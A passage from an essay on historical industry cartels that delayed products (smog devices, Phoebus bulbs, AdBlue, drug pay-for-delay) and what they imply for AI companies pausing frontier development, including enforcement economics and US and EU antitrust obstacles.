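Chrysler applied for certification in October 1963 and soon began delivering cleaner cars to Los Angeles County, which said it would buy only such cars for its fleet of 4,000 vehicles. Ford's president, Arjay Miller, wrote that "Chrysler is playing us as suckers", and Ford began offering the county cleaner cars too. But Chrysler told Ford that it wanted to cooperate again. It joined the other carmakers in setting the 1967 model year as the industry's target for California, and did not put the system on its ordinary 1965 cars, although it had told an outside firm that it could. Ford was preparing for 1966 but recommended keeping 1967 as its "public posture".

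The state board ended the wait on 17 June 1964, when it certified four devices from companies outside the car industry. This brought the limits into force for 1966 models. Within two months the four main carmakers said they could meet the limits with their own systems. A board member later testified that the board had not been satisfied with the outsiders' devices and had approved them to force the carmakers to act. None of the four devices ever went onto a new car, and the board member thought the carmakers' systems worked better. The outside companies got almost nothing for the money they spent, but they shortened the delay by at least a year.

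#### What the courts decided

No court found that the carmakers had delayed anything. A grand jury sat for 18 months without returning an indictment, according to *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970), the opinion in which the same California federal court approved the settlement. In January 1969 the Justice Department brought a civil suit instead. Time reported that the suit accused the carmakers of delaying the crankcase valve by a year and of falsely calling exhaust controls on 1966 models technologically impossible. The carmakers denied wrongdoing, and Chrysler said the charges would discourage joint work on pollution.

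After eight months of negotiation, the two sides agreed to a consent decree, a court-approved settlement that bound the carmakers without a finding of guilt or an admission from them. The decree barred them from agreeing to delay devices or restrict publicity about them, ordered them to leave the 1955 agreement, and made them license the patents that agreement covered to anyone free of charge. The State of Washington's *Plaintiffs' Brief in Support of Motion for Leave to File Complaint* (1970) includes the full decree. Attorney General John Mitchell said a trial might have taken ten years and held up action on pollution. Burton complained that the settlement had deprived the public of an open trial.

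States and cities then sued, asking the court to make the carmakers fit pollution controls to cars already on the road. They claimed that the industry had delayed the crankcase valve nationwide for three model years and an improved, sealed version for seven, but by 1973 they had conceded that proof of any specific delay was not part of the case. Judge Manuel Real assumed, without deciding, that there had been some agreement to delay, and he called the results of the carmakers' cooperation "less than spectacular". He dismissed 34 suits anyway, because antitrust law protects competition and the plaintiffs wanted a remedy for dirty air.

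The original decree had also stopped the carmakers from exchanging confidential technical information. In 1981 the Justice Department tried to relax the decree, but the same court set the change aside in *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1981) because the department had skipped the legally required public procedure. A year later the court's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) allowed joint research again and kept the ban on agreements to delay installation in place for five more years. Regulators had come to distinguish joint research from agreements on timing. That distinction matters for AI companies, which might want to share safety work whether or not antitrust law lets them agree on the pace of development.

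### The Phoebus light-bulb cartel

In December 1924 the world's main light-bulb makers set up a cartel called Phoebus, based in Geneva. Its members included Osram of Germany, Philips of the Netherlands and Compagnie des Lampes of France. General Electric of the United States took part through foreign affiliates. The members divided the world into territories and gave each member a sales quota. They also agreed that ordinary household bulbs should last 1,000 hours, although many bulbs then on sale lasted 1,500 or more.

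The historian Markus Krajewski used company archives to describe how Phoebus enforced the standard. Factories regularly sent sample bulbs to a central laboratory in Switzerland, which burned them until they failed. Members whose bulbs strayed too far from 1,000 hours paid a fine for every thousand bulbs sold. Even with this enforcement, members took eight years to cut the average life of tested bulbs from about 1,800 hours in 1926 to 1,205 hours in the 1933–34 financial year.

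Members also looked for ways around the limit on bulb life. A bulb built for a higher voltage than the household supply runs cooler and lasts longer, so a member could sell longer-lived bulbs by changing the voltage on the label. According to Conversable Economist's *The Light Bulb Cartel and Planned Obsolescence* (2014), at least one did, and the cartel found out from its routine voltage statistics. Anton Philips, the head of Philips, complained to a General Electric executive that this was "a very dangerous practice" that hurt the members' total sales, and reminded him of the "very strenuous efforts" they had made to get away from long-lived bulbs.

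The letter is good evidence of motive, but 1,000 hours may still have been a sensible standard. A cooler filament lasts longer but gives less light for the same electricity. Suppose a 60-watt bulb lasts 1,000 hours, and a bulb that lasts 2,500 hours needs 68 watts to give the same light. Over 2,500 hours, the long-lived bulb uses 170 kilowatt-hours instead of 150 and saves one and a half bulbs. It saves money only if a bulb costs more than the price of about 13 kilowatt-hours of electricity. *Incandescent Light Bulb Lifetime*, a post on the forum Scanalyst, makes this case and adds that 2,500-hour bulbs were later available in the United States but few people bought them.

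The argument depends on bulbs being cheap. Phoebus limited its members' sales, which tended to keep prices up, and households gain more from longer-lasting bulbs when bulbs cost more. So the best bulb lifetime for customers was probably longer under the cartel than it would have been under competition.

Britain's Monopolies and Restrictive Practices Commission examined the trade in 1951 and rejected as "misconceived" the charge that Phoebus had shortened bulb life to sell more bulbs. Its report, quoted in Wikipedia's *Phoebus cartel*, says that British bulbs had been designed for an average minimum life of 1,000 hours both before the agreement and since. The commission reasoned that no single lifetime suits every user, and standards officials, the electricity authority and most manufacturers had told it that 1,000 hours was the best compromise.

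The commission's findings and the archives don't necessarily conflict. If manufacturers before 1924 aimed for at least 1,000 hours and often exceeded it, Phoebus turned a minimum into a maximum. The commission noted that nobody had made the allegation in evidence to it, so it probably never considered letters like Philips's. The standard's survival in Britain is weak evidence that 1,000 hours suited most people, because British lamp makers were still cooperating. On the day the report came out, a minister told Parliament that members of the Electric Lamp Manufacturers' Association supplied about 60 per cent of lamps and agreed on which types to make (Hansard, 1951). There is better evidence from America, where customers later had a choice and mostly kept to 1,000 hours.

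Outsiders weakened Phoebus before the war ended it. General Electric's basic patents expired between 1929 and 1933, small Japanese workshops exported cheap bulbs in large numbers, and a Scandinavian cooperative called Luma began making its own in 1931. The agreement was meant to run until 1955, but the members could not maintain it once their countries were at war, and it had lapsed by 1940, after about 15 years. The cartel made an existing product worse, but no one can show that it delayed a better bulb.

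### The German carmakers and AdBlue

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs. Carmakers can remove most of them by spraying a urea solution, sold as AdBlue, into the exhaust, where it helps turn the gases into nitrogen and water. Spraying more makes the exhaust cleaner, up to a point, but empties the tank sooner. If a driver refills the tank only at a service every 16,000 kilometres, a car with a 16-litre tank can use one litre per 1,000 kilometres, and a car with a 32-litre tank can use two.

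Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, held regular technical meetings about systems that use AdBlue to clean diesel exhaust. The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, found that between 25 June 2009 and 1 October 2014 they agreed on AdBlue tank sizes and on how far a car should go between refills, and reached a common understanding of average AdBlue consumption. All of them had technology that could clean exhaust better than the law required, but agreeing on tank sizes and refill distances assured each that the others would not compete by using it to do so.

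In July 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler would have owed about €727 million but paid nothing, because it had revealed the cartel. All three admitted taking part and settled. The Commission had never before punished a cartel only for limiting technical development, with no price fixing or market sharing, so it reduced the fines by a further 20%.

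The Commission did not estimate when cleaner cars would otherwise have gone on sale, or how much cleaner they would have been. EU law treats an agreement to limit technical development as harmful by its nature, so the Commission only had to show that the companies had removed the uncertainty about whether any of them would go beyond the legal minimum. The five years and three months in its decision is how long the agreement lasted, not the length of a delay, and AdBlue systems were on sale throughout. The Commission also found no evidence that the companies had coordinated the use of illegal software to cheat emissions tests, the practice behind Volkswagen's separate diesel scandal, so the agreement can't be blamed for the emissions from that cheating.

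The case is stronger evidence of an agreement than the American one, since the participants admitted it, but weaker evidence of the agreement's effect. A company acting alone might also have chosen small tanks, which save weight and space, and drivers dislike refilling them. Some of the competition that the agreement suppressed might therefore have been weak anyway.

### What held the agreements together

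| Agreement | Main members | What members could check | Penalty for cheating | What weakened or ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US smog devices, 1955–1969 | Four large carmakers | Whether a competitor had announced or fitted a device | Threats of bad publicity | State rules, outside device makers, a federal suit |
| Phoebus, 1924 to about 1940 | A handful of large lamp makers | Hours a bulb lasted, measured in a laboratory | Fines set by the number of bulbs sold | New producers, expiring patents, the war |
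| AdBlue, 2009–2014 | Three German groups | Tank size and refill distance | No formal penalty in the Commission's account | Daimler revealed it to regulators after it had ended |

Only Phoebus built an inspection system. It was also the only one of the three agreements that was expensive to monitor, since a bulb that lasts 1,000 hours looks the same as one that lasts 1,800. The carmakers could see from advertisements and parked cars whether anyone had broken their agreements. They also needed less enforcement because a cheat could profit from a better product only by selling it openly, and a competitor could then copy it.

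An AI pause would be easy to check in this way only if it covered releases, which are public, as Chrysler's cleaner cars were. But a company that keeps training in secret, or uses an unreleased model in its own research, can gain a large lead before its competitors see anything. In the repeated game, slower detection and a larger gain from cheating both mean that companies must care more about the future for the pause to hold. The members would need something like the Swiss laboratory, with inspectors who could see inside the data centres.

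Outsiders weakened Phoebus and forced the carmakers to move on exhaust controls. The four device makers didn't have to sell anything, because their existence was enough for a state board to make the carmakers act. AI companies outside a pause would put similar pressure on those in it if their models were nearly as capable as the leaders'. But California wanted faster progress on clean exhaust, whereas a government that supported an AI pause could require outsiders to join it.

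Government support would also change how companies enforced an agreement to pause. Members of a secret cartel can't take a cheating member to court, and each has to worry that another will confess in return for immunity, as Daimler did. Companies that paused openly and lawfully wouldn't have that worry, and they could use public inspectors and enforceable fines. A fine that takes away the gain from cheating works even when members care little about the future.

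A pause motivated by risk may lack the profit that cartel members get from holding back. In the example, each member earned 10 a year by cooperating and would have earned 5 by competing. If a pause instead cut each company's profit to 3 a year, profit alone would not make a company keep its word, however much weight it gave the future. The company would have to value the reduction in danger at more than 2 a year for an agreement without fines to hold at all, and at 7 a year to be as reliable as a cartel member earning 10. It would also need to believe that the others would resume if it did.

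## Whether AI companies can pause alone or by agreement

A company that pauses alone needs nobody's consent and runs no antitrust risk. OpenAI did something similar in February 2019, when it announced a language model called GPT-2 but published only a much smaller version, saying that people might use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November. But in August, two computer scientists from Brown University had published a full-size replica they had trained themselves, so OpenAI's nine-month delay kept such a model from the public for only about six months. OpenAI continued its research throughout and announced the far larger GPT-3 in 2020.

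### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic went further on 30 November 2026, when Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to January. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that he wanted the time mainly to secure the model's weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run it, and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it acts on its developers' intentions and on human values. He said that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if it needed to.

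*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) describes two further steps. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests, and this has delayed some launches. It will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model in research aimed at making later models more capable. Amodei called the waiting period an experiment and said it might get longer.

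Anthropic is also moving staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, it had already transferred dozens of technical staff indefinitely, mainly from the teams that train and run its models. More than 100 others, including several senior leaders, are now following them. These transfers may slow Anthropic more than the late training run does, because AI already writes most of its code, but people with the experience to choose the right experiments are harder to replace.

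Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the training delay is real. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. If so, the next run would have started in January regardless, and the pause caused no delay. Another reader answered that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Amodei wrote that Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee. They could compare the announcement with the company's earlier training schedule.

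Investors didn't punish Anthropic for waiting. Nolan reported that its shares, which had started trading earlier in November, rose about 7% when the market opened. But rumours that it had found a way to defeat encryption, which the company had not confirmed, had circulated over the weekend, so the rise may have had little to do with the delay.

### Why a late training run delays so little

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate what these steps would achieve. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gave a median estimate that the pretraining delay would push back dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, and thought the true figure was slightly higher. The group expects the 14-day wait to cause a longer delay. If Anthropic kept it up throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, the full automation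 of that research would come about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later.

The first figure looks absurdly small for a six-week delay, but some simple arithmetic shows how it can arise. Suppose the next model would make Anthropic's research 5% faster than the current one does. During a 42-day delay, the researchers carry on with the current model and do 42 days of work. With the new model they would have done what now takes 44.1 days. They are therefore 2.1 days behind, and at the new, faster pace they need 2 days to catch up. Every later milestone slips by those 2 days. In general:

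slip = length of the delay × (1 − 1 ÷ speed-up)

The speed-up here is the next model's advantage over the current one, not over using no AI. If the next model doubled the speed of research, the same 42-day delay would set research back 21 days. The setback can never exceed 42 days.

Two other things shrink it. The January run will use any better methods the researchers find in the meantime, so the late model should be stronger than the one that would have arrived on time. The chips reserved for pretraining can also run other experiments until then. The AI Futures Project's model is much more elaborate than this formula, but in both, research continues during the delay.

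The 14-day wait adds up because it applies to one model after another. If each new model doubled the speed of research, each wait would delay progress by 7 days, and six in a row would delay it by 42. The mathematician Olle Häggström, a critic of Anthropic, made a more generous estimate of 84 days in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He also assumed six generations, but supposed that no progress happens during the waits.

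Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures Project's latest forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that during the wait, researchers keep working with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Lifland used the same forecasting model, so their result doesn't independently confirm that group's estimates. They compare it with Amodei's hope, in the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

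These figures come from forecasts with wide ranges. Lifland's group also wants a much longer slowdown, so it has some reason to stress how little six weeks would achieve. Still, it called the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and welcomed it as practice. A larger uncertainty is which models the promise covers, because Anthropic will decide whether a new model advances the frontier. A company that improved its models in many small steps could decide that few of those steps advanced it.

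Amodei instead called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That comparison makes sense for sales, since customers will get the next model later while competitors' products improve, but it is less useful for judging the danger. If a competitor reaches the same capabilities first, the world may not gain even the 2 to 3 days.

### Whether one company should stop

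Häggström thinks Anthropic should abandon the project. He compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, for whom slowing down is not enough. In his view, a company on course to destroy the world must take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its competitors do. Amodei rejects the premise. He believes developers can build AI safely, that its benefits are large, and that authoritarian states must not build it first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe AI was impossible.

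In autumn 2026 the argument got an acronym, SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) says it means that people who think their AI company is recklessly building something that could end the world should leave at once and tell the media and governments why. Häggström applies it to whole companies as well. The blogger Scott Alexander supports a global pause but opposes SURA. He wants to keep a fallback in which the more careful companies race ahead, use their lead to make their most powerful models safer, and release them at the last moment before less careful competitors catch up.

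Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replies that this fallback leads to the same actions as a plan to dominate the world through AI, since under both the good side builds dangerous systems as fast as it can. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, argues that those who go on building something that might kill everyone bear the burden of proof and need a very good reason to continue. He adds that he and Alexander differ less in practice than it first appears.

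Much of the dispute depends on two estimates: how much safer the world is with a careful company in the lead, and how likely others are to follow a company that stops. For the first, a reader replying to StanislavKrym offered an 80% chance that things go well if Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly, and a 60% chance if someone else does. Suppose also that a pause everyone joined would raise the chance to 95%. Stopping for good would then be better only if the chance that the others follow is at least about 57%, because 0.57 × 95 + 0.43 × 60 is about 80. Few people would put the chance that high, since no laboratory paused after the 2023 letter.

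The calculation changes if the company can resume training. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) defends a pause in which one company announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments too. It moves those researchers to alignment and product work, and resumes training if the others don't follow. If a failed attempt would shrink the company's lead enough to lower the chance of a good outcome from 80% to 78%, the pause is worth trying when the chance that others follow is at least 12%. For someone who thinks that Anthropic would build AI no more safely than its competitors, even a smaller chance is enough, because losing the lead to a competitor wouldn't make a good outcome less likely.

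Irving also disputes the common view that a conditional promise is easier to get from a company than a pause. To keep a promise to pause if others do, executives must judge from ambiguous evidence whether the others have paused, and companies seldom act on such evidence. A company that stops alone can define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects and adapt the definition later to suit others. But a definition written around one company's teams is hard for its competitors to check or copy.

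A company acting alone might also change its competitors' behaviour without persuading them of anything. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for some safety practice, and those companies then adopt the practice. He runs one of the competing companies, so his account needs independent support, and the smog case supplies a little. After Los Angeles County said it would buy only cleaner cars, Chrysler decided to supply them, which quickly led Ford to do the same. But the county was rewarding a better product, whereas an AI company that paused would have a worse product than it could have had, and would need customers or staff who cared enough about the pause to choose it anyway.

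### Anthropic's conditional offer

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it would "expect" to slow or pause its own work if its closest competitors verifiably did so too. It wanted several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, each able to check that the others had stopped. It also wanted rules on what would start and end a pause and who would decide. It argued that pausing alone would only change which company was in the lead.

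The word "expect" makes this a forecast of the company's behaviour, not a promise, and nobody could meet the condition at the time because no system for checking existed. The offer was still unusual. It gave competitors a public statement to hold the company to, and it made clear that governments or researchers would have to supply a way to check.

In a report published the day before Anthropic's, OpenAI said that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules and that no single laboratory should decide the pace of AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*. Anthropic did not propose to decide the pace by itself either, so the two positions are closer than they sound. But OpenAI's position gave the company no reason to pause before governments acted.

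### How much the companies would need to care about the future

An agreement to pause might be harder to sustain among AI companies than between the two firms in the earlier example. There, a firm that cheated earned 25 for one year, and the agreement to hold back a product could last if each firm gave next year's profit a weight of at least 0.75. An AI company that secretly trained a much better model might earn far more than 25. If it earned 100 and the other profits stayed the same, at 10 a year from restraint and 5 a year after a collapse, the required weight would rise to (100 − 10) ÷ (100 − 5), or about 0.95.

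A company patient enough to weigh next year's profit at 0.97 would also have to believe that the agreement had at least a 98% chance of surviving each year. Several changes would make the condition easier to meet:

| What changes | Weight needed on next year's profit |
|---|---|
| Nothing: 100 for cheating, 10 for restraint, 5 after a collapse | 0.95 |
| Customers or governments reward restraint, which now earns 20 | 0.84 |
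| Competitors can copy a new model quickly, so cheating earns 30 | 0.80 |
| Companies fear the renewed race, and value a collapse at −40 | 0.64 |
| Inspectors expose cheating within a month | 0.52 |

Inspection helps most in this example. If the prize builds up evenly over the year, a company that inspectors catch after a month has gained only a twelfth of the extra 90, or 7.5. The company must still value next month's profit at about 0.95 of this month's, but that means valuing next year's profit at only about half of this year's (0.947^12 ≈ 0.52). Even an impatient company would pass that test. The result depends on the prize building up gradually, because if one month of cheating gave a company a permanent lead, monthly inspection would come too late.

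Fear of a race helps only if the companies feel it. A company that thought its competitors' fears were exaggerated would value a collapse at 5 while they valued it at −40, and it would be the most likely to cheat. The effect of a fine doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs about danger. In this example, a fine of 100 due a year later would cancel the gain from cheating for a company with a weight of 0.9.

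None of this works for long if companies outside the agreement can catch up. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei estimated that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Suppose a company gives next year's profit a weight of 0.9 relative to this year's, but sees an even chance that a Chinese competitor will overtake the group within the year and end the pause. The weight then falls to 0.45, which is too low to keep the company in the pause even with monthly inspection. This is a commercial reason for Anthropic's insistence that several countries take part.

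### Pausing when a model fails a test

The best-developed plan for such an agreement is Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing*. When a model fails a test for a dangerous capability, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, its developer pauses work on it, and other developers pause work on similar models once notified. The developers then investigate the capability, find ways to contain it, and resume work once their models meet safety thresholds fixed in advance. The plan thus specifies what starts a pause and what ends it, which are two of the questions in Anthropic's June essay. Who decides depends on which of four versions the developers adopt.

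American antitrust law treats a pause by agreement very differently from one a company undertakes alone. Nicholas Felstead, who studies antitrust and AI at the Center for Law & AI Risk, analyzes the legal risks in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026). Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. But they treat a few kinds as illegal per se, which means they condemn them without considering any justification. Agreements between competitors to limit output are a standard example, and an agreement to stop developing and releasing models looks much like one.

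In the mildest version, each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. This carries little legal risk, since a court can't find a Section 1 violation without an agreement. Anthropic's November steps are safe for the same reason. So is a company that stops after watching a competitor stop, provided the two have not arranged it.

A formal agreement to pause carries the most legal risk. The companies would promise one another to hold back products, and a court could treat that as a bare limit on output and condemn it without considering their reasons. Alaga and Schuett also suggest that each developer sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and order the pauses. Felstead finds this more defensible, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work, much as a direct agreement would. Separate contracts don't always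 protect competitors from liability. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld a finding that Apple had organised a price conspiracy among book publishers, although each publisher had signed its own contract with Apple.

The last version is a law that requires developers to test their models and pause when one fails. Companies that obey the law are not conspiring, so most of the antitrust problem disappears.

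An agreement that could survive the temptation to cheat would therefore also be the easiest to prosecute. Written commitments, notices of failed tests, inspections and fines lower the required weight from 0.95, but in court they are also evidence of the competitors' agreement and its terms.

#### Safety as a defence

The companies would argue that they paused to protect the public from the dangers of competing over capabilities. The Supreme Court rejected nearly the same argument in 1978, in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. An engineers' association had banned its members from competitive bidding and claimed that competition on price would lead to shoddy work and endanger public safety. The Court called this argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It held that Congress had decided competition gives better results, and that an industry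 could not exempt itself by arguing that competition was dangerous.

Felstead suggests that a court might treat frontier AI differently because its risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who have no dealings with the companies. The second reason seems weak, because a collapsing bridge can also kill people who never hired the engineer. The scale of the danger and the design of the scheme are better distinctions. The engineers' ban covered every bid and had no end date, while a test-based pause would cover only models like the one that failed and would end when developers met a set threshold.

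A company's lawyers have to consider what an antitrust suit would cost even if the company won. Private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses, so customers who proved $1 billion of harm could collect $3 billion. State attorneys general can sue even when federal officials choose not to. After the American carmakers settled with the Justice Department over smog devices, states and cities brought their own suits, and the courts took years to resolve them.

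European competition law is also an obstacle. The European Commission fined the German carmakers for agreeing to limit technical development, even though they had not fixed prices, and it can act against agreements that affect European customers wherever the companies are based. Companies can defend an agreement under European law by showing that its benefits outweigh its harm to competition and reach consumers, but a US exemption would not settle whether the agreement meets that test.

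OpenAI's charter contains a commitment that raises the same problem. It states that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start helping it. The charter's typical trigger is a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, argues that stopping by itself could count as a unilateral act. Helping would need the other company's consent, which could make the whole arrangement an agreement to restrict output. The clause is so vague about which projects qualify that OpenAI may never have to act on it.

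Joint testing is easier to defend than a joint pause. OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, but only models that were already public. Felstead thinks they may have avoided unreleased models for fear of regulators. If he is right, the law has already weakened, without any lawsuit, a form of cooperation that doesn't limit any company's output.

### Ways to make a joint pause lawful

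The quickest remedy would be new guidance from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share federal antitrust enforcement. Their joint guidelines on collaboration among competitors described which arrangements were unlikely to raise antitrust problems, but the agencies withdrew them in December 2024. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and later its chair, voted against the withdrawal. Between March and June 2026 the agencies opened a joint public inquiry into replacing the guidelines, and several submissions asked them to protect safety work between AI laboratories. The agencies had not issued a replacement when Felstead wrote at the end of June. He wants any new guidelines to explain when courts and officials should judge a pause by the rule of reason. Guidelines do not bind courts, private plaintiffs or the states, so companies that followed them could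 still be sued.

Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review of a specific proposal before they carry it out. They would have to disclose the proposal in detail and wait to learn whether federal prosecutors objected. Even if prosecutors did not object, states and private plaintiffs could still sue.

Congress could instead amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which it first passed in 1984 to encourage joint research. For ventures that qualify, the act guarantees that courts will apply the rule of reason and limits damages to the actual loss instead of triple the loss. It covers joint experiments, testing and exchanges of research, so some AI safety work might qualify already. But the act expressly excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead proposes an exception for restrictions that demonstrably reduce a risk, provided that they are public,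 temporary and open to review. The exception could apply only after a specific trigger, such as the discovery of a dangerous capability.

His other model is a 2015 law in which Congress exempted companies from antitrust rules when they share information about cyber threats. A similar exemption for AI would let a developer tell its competitors that its model had failed a test. It wouldn't let them agree on what to do next, so it would protect the notices in Alaga and Schuett's scheme but not the pause.

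A law requiring companies to pause at set danger thresholds would remove the most legal risk, though Felstead thought it the least likely remedy in the near term. Companies could campaign together for a mandatory waiting period or limit, because US antitrust law generally protects joint lobbying for legislation, even when the law would reduce competition. The employees and companies that endorsed "Pacing the Frontier" took that route when they asked the government for help. Settling the matter among themselves, as some critics say companies should, would carry more legal risk.

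Antitrust law doesn't excuse companies from pausing alone, because it doesn't require any company to start a training run, whether Anthropic's in November or any company's in January.

### The danger of collusion

Antitrust officials have reason to distrust a joint pause. In the earlier example of two AI companies, each kept 80 if both held back and 30 if both built new models, so each would gain 50 from a pause even if the danger were imaginary. They would save the cost of training while customers went on paying for old models. Companies with weak products would gain the most, because a pause would protect them from the strongest new releases.

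Such an arrangement can look respectable, as the carmakers' smog agreement did when the industry presented its cooperation as the quickest way to cleaner air.

One reply is that some profit from pausing would help a pause last. The companies in the table above need less patience when restraint is more profitable, so a pause that didn't reduce their profits would last longer than one that did. But the same profit gives them a reason to prolong the pause after the danger has passed, because a company that gained 50 a year from waiting would have little incentive to conclude that its models were safe again.

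Felstead doesn't want a general exemption for AI companies, and his narrow one depends on conditions that keep a safety pause from covering ordinary collusion. Several of these could be built into the scheme. Independent testers, not the companies, could decide when a model has failed and when work may resume. The pause could expire on a fixed date unless an official renewed it, and the companies could stay free to compete on price and existing products. A developer outside the agreement could challenge it if members used it to keep newcomers out.

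## Paying, buying or blocking a challenger

The members of a joint pause all have to hold back their own products, and any of them can cheat. A company that faces a single challenger has the simpler option of paying it to wait. Suppose a drug maker earns 100 a year as the only seller of a medicine. If a second company launches a cheap copy, the drug maker's profit falls to 40 and the newcomer earns 20. The newcomer will stay out for anything above 20 a year, and the drug maker will pay anything below the 60 it would lose to the copy. At a payment of 35, the drug maker keeps 65 instead of 40, and the newcomer gets 35 instead of 20. Both gains come from patients and insurers, who keep paying the old price.

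### Pay-for-delay settlements

In most industries, courts would treat paying a rival to stay off the market as a cartel agreement. American drug makers could make such a payment as part of a patent settlement. Under the Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984, a company can seek approval for a generic, a copy of a brand-name drug, before the brand's patents expire. It must declare that the patents are invalid or that its copy doesn't infringe them. The brand's maker usually sues, and the two sides often settle before a court decides.

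Suppose the patent has ten years left and each side has an even chance of winning in court. A trial is then worth 100 to the generic company, which has a 50% chance of earning 20 a year for ten years, and 700 to the brand's maker. They could settle by letting the generic in after five years, which gives each side as much as it would expect from a trial, without the legal bills. Or the brand's maker could pay the generic company 200 to stay out for all ten years. The brand's maker then gets 800, the generic company gets 200, and patients wait five years longer for the generic than under the other settlement.

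The Federal Trade Commission's staff study *Pay-for-Delay* (2010) covered 218 final settlements that brand and generic drug companies filed in fiscal years 2004 to 2009. In 66 of them, the generic company received some compensation and agreed to delay its entry. On average, weighted by sales, those deals kept generics off the market nearly 17 months longer than settlements without payment.

The staff also estimated that the deals would cost buyers about $3.5 billion a year. They predicted that each year's new deals would cover drugs with $3.2 billion in annual sales. Generics would have saved buyers 77% of that, and the extra delay averaged 1.42 years. Other plausible assumptions gave estimates from $0.6 billion to $7.5 billion. A single company could gain a great deal. According to *Top Twenty Pay For Delay Drugs* (2013), a report by the campaign group U.S. PIRG, the chief executive of Cephalon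 reportedly said that a deal protecting its drug Provigil brought "$4 billion in sales that no one expected".

Paying one challenger was often enough to delay the others. The first company to challenge a patent can earn 180 days as the only generic seller, and later challengers usually have to wait until those days are over. If the first challenger agrees to stay out of the market, it can delay the later ones, an effect the staff called a "cork in the bottle". Of the 66 deals, 51 were with a first challenger.

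The law firm Jones Day's *FTC Staff Report Criticizes Pharmaceutical Patent Settlements* (2010) called the study "a political document". The agency did have a side, since it was suing over such deals at the time and wanted Congress to ban them. A more specific weakness is that the staff measured the time from signing to generic entry and described no adjustment for how long each patent had left to run. If companies tended to pay when a patent was young, some of the 17-month delay would have happened anyway. The finding that 152 of the 218 settlements involved no such payment is more reliable, and it undercuts the industry's argument that companies can't settle without one.

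#### After the Actavis ruling

The number of deals has closely followed court rulings. An appeals court held in 2003 that the deals were illegal per se, and companies filed none in fiscal 2004. From 2005 other appeals courts upheld them, and companies began making them again.

The Supreme Court took up the question in 2013, in a case about AndroGel, a testosterone gel. Solvay had patented it in 2003 and sued the companies that wanted to sell copies, including Actavis. Actavis agreed to wait until 2015 to sell its version, and Solvay agreed to pay it an estimated $19–30 million a year for nine years. According to UNCTAD's *Federal Trade Commission v. Actavis Inc* (2020), a summary by the UN's trade and development body, the Court rejected two simple tests. One would have allowed any deal within the scope of the patent, and the other would have presumed every such payment illegal. The Court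 chose the rule of reason instead. According to Cozen O'Connor's *Supreme Court*, a law firm's note, the justices were particularly worried that paying a first challenger removes "the most motivated challenger, and the one closest to introducing competition".

The newest official counts appear in the Federal Trade Commission's *Overview of Agreements Filed in FY 2021*, which the agency published in January 2025:

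| Fiscal year | Final settlements | With delay and payment | Same, leaving out deals that paid only legal fees under $7 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| 2006 | 28 | 14 | 13 |
| 2009 | 68 | 19 | 11 |
| 2012 | 140 | 40 | 33 |
| 2014 | 160 | 21 | 11 |
| 2016 | 232 | 30 | 1 |
| 2021 | 199 | 33 | 0 |

Large open payments had almost vanished within three years of the ruling. Agreed entry dates persisted, and 190 of the 199 settlements in 2021 still restricted the generic in some way. Without a payment, though, the date should roughly reflect how strong the patent is, as in the five-year settlement above.

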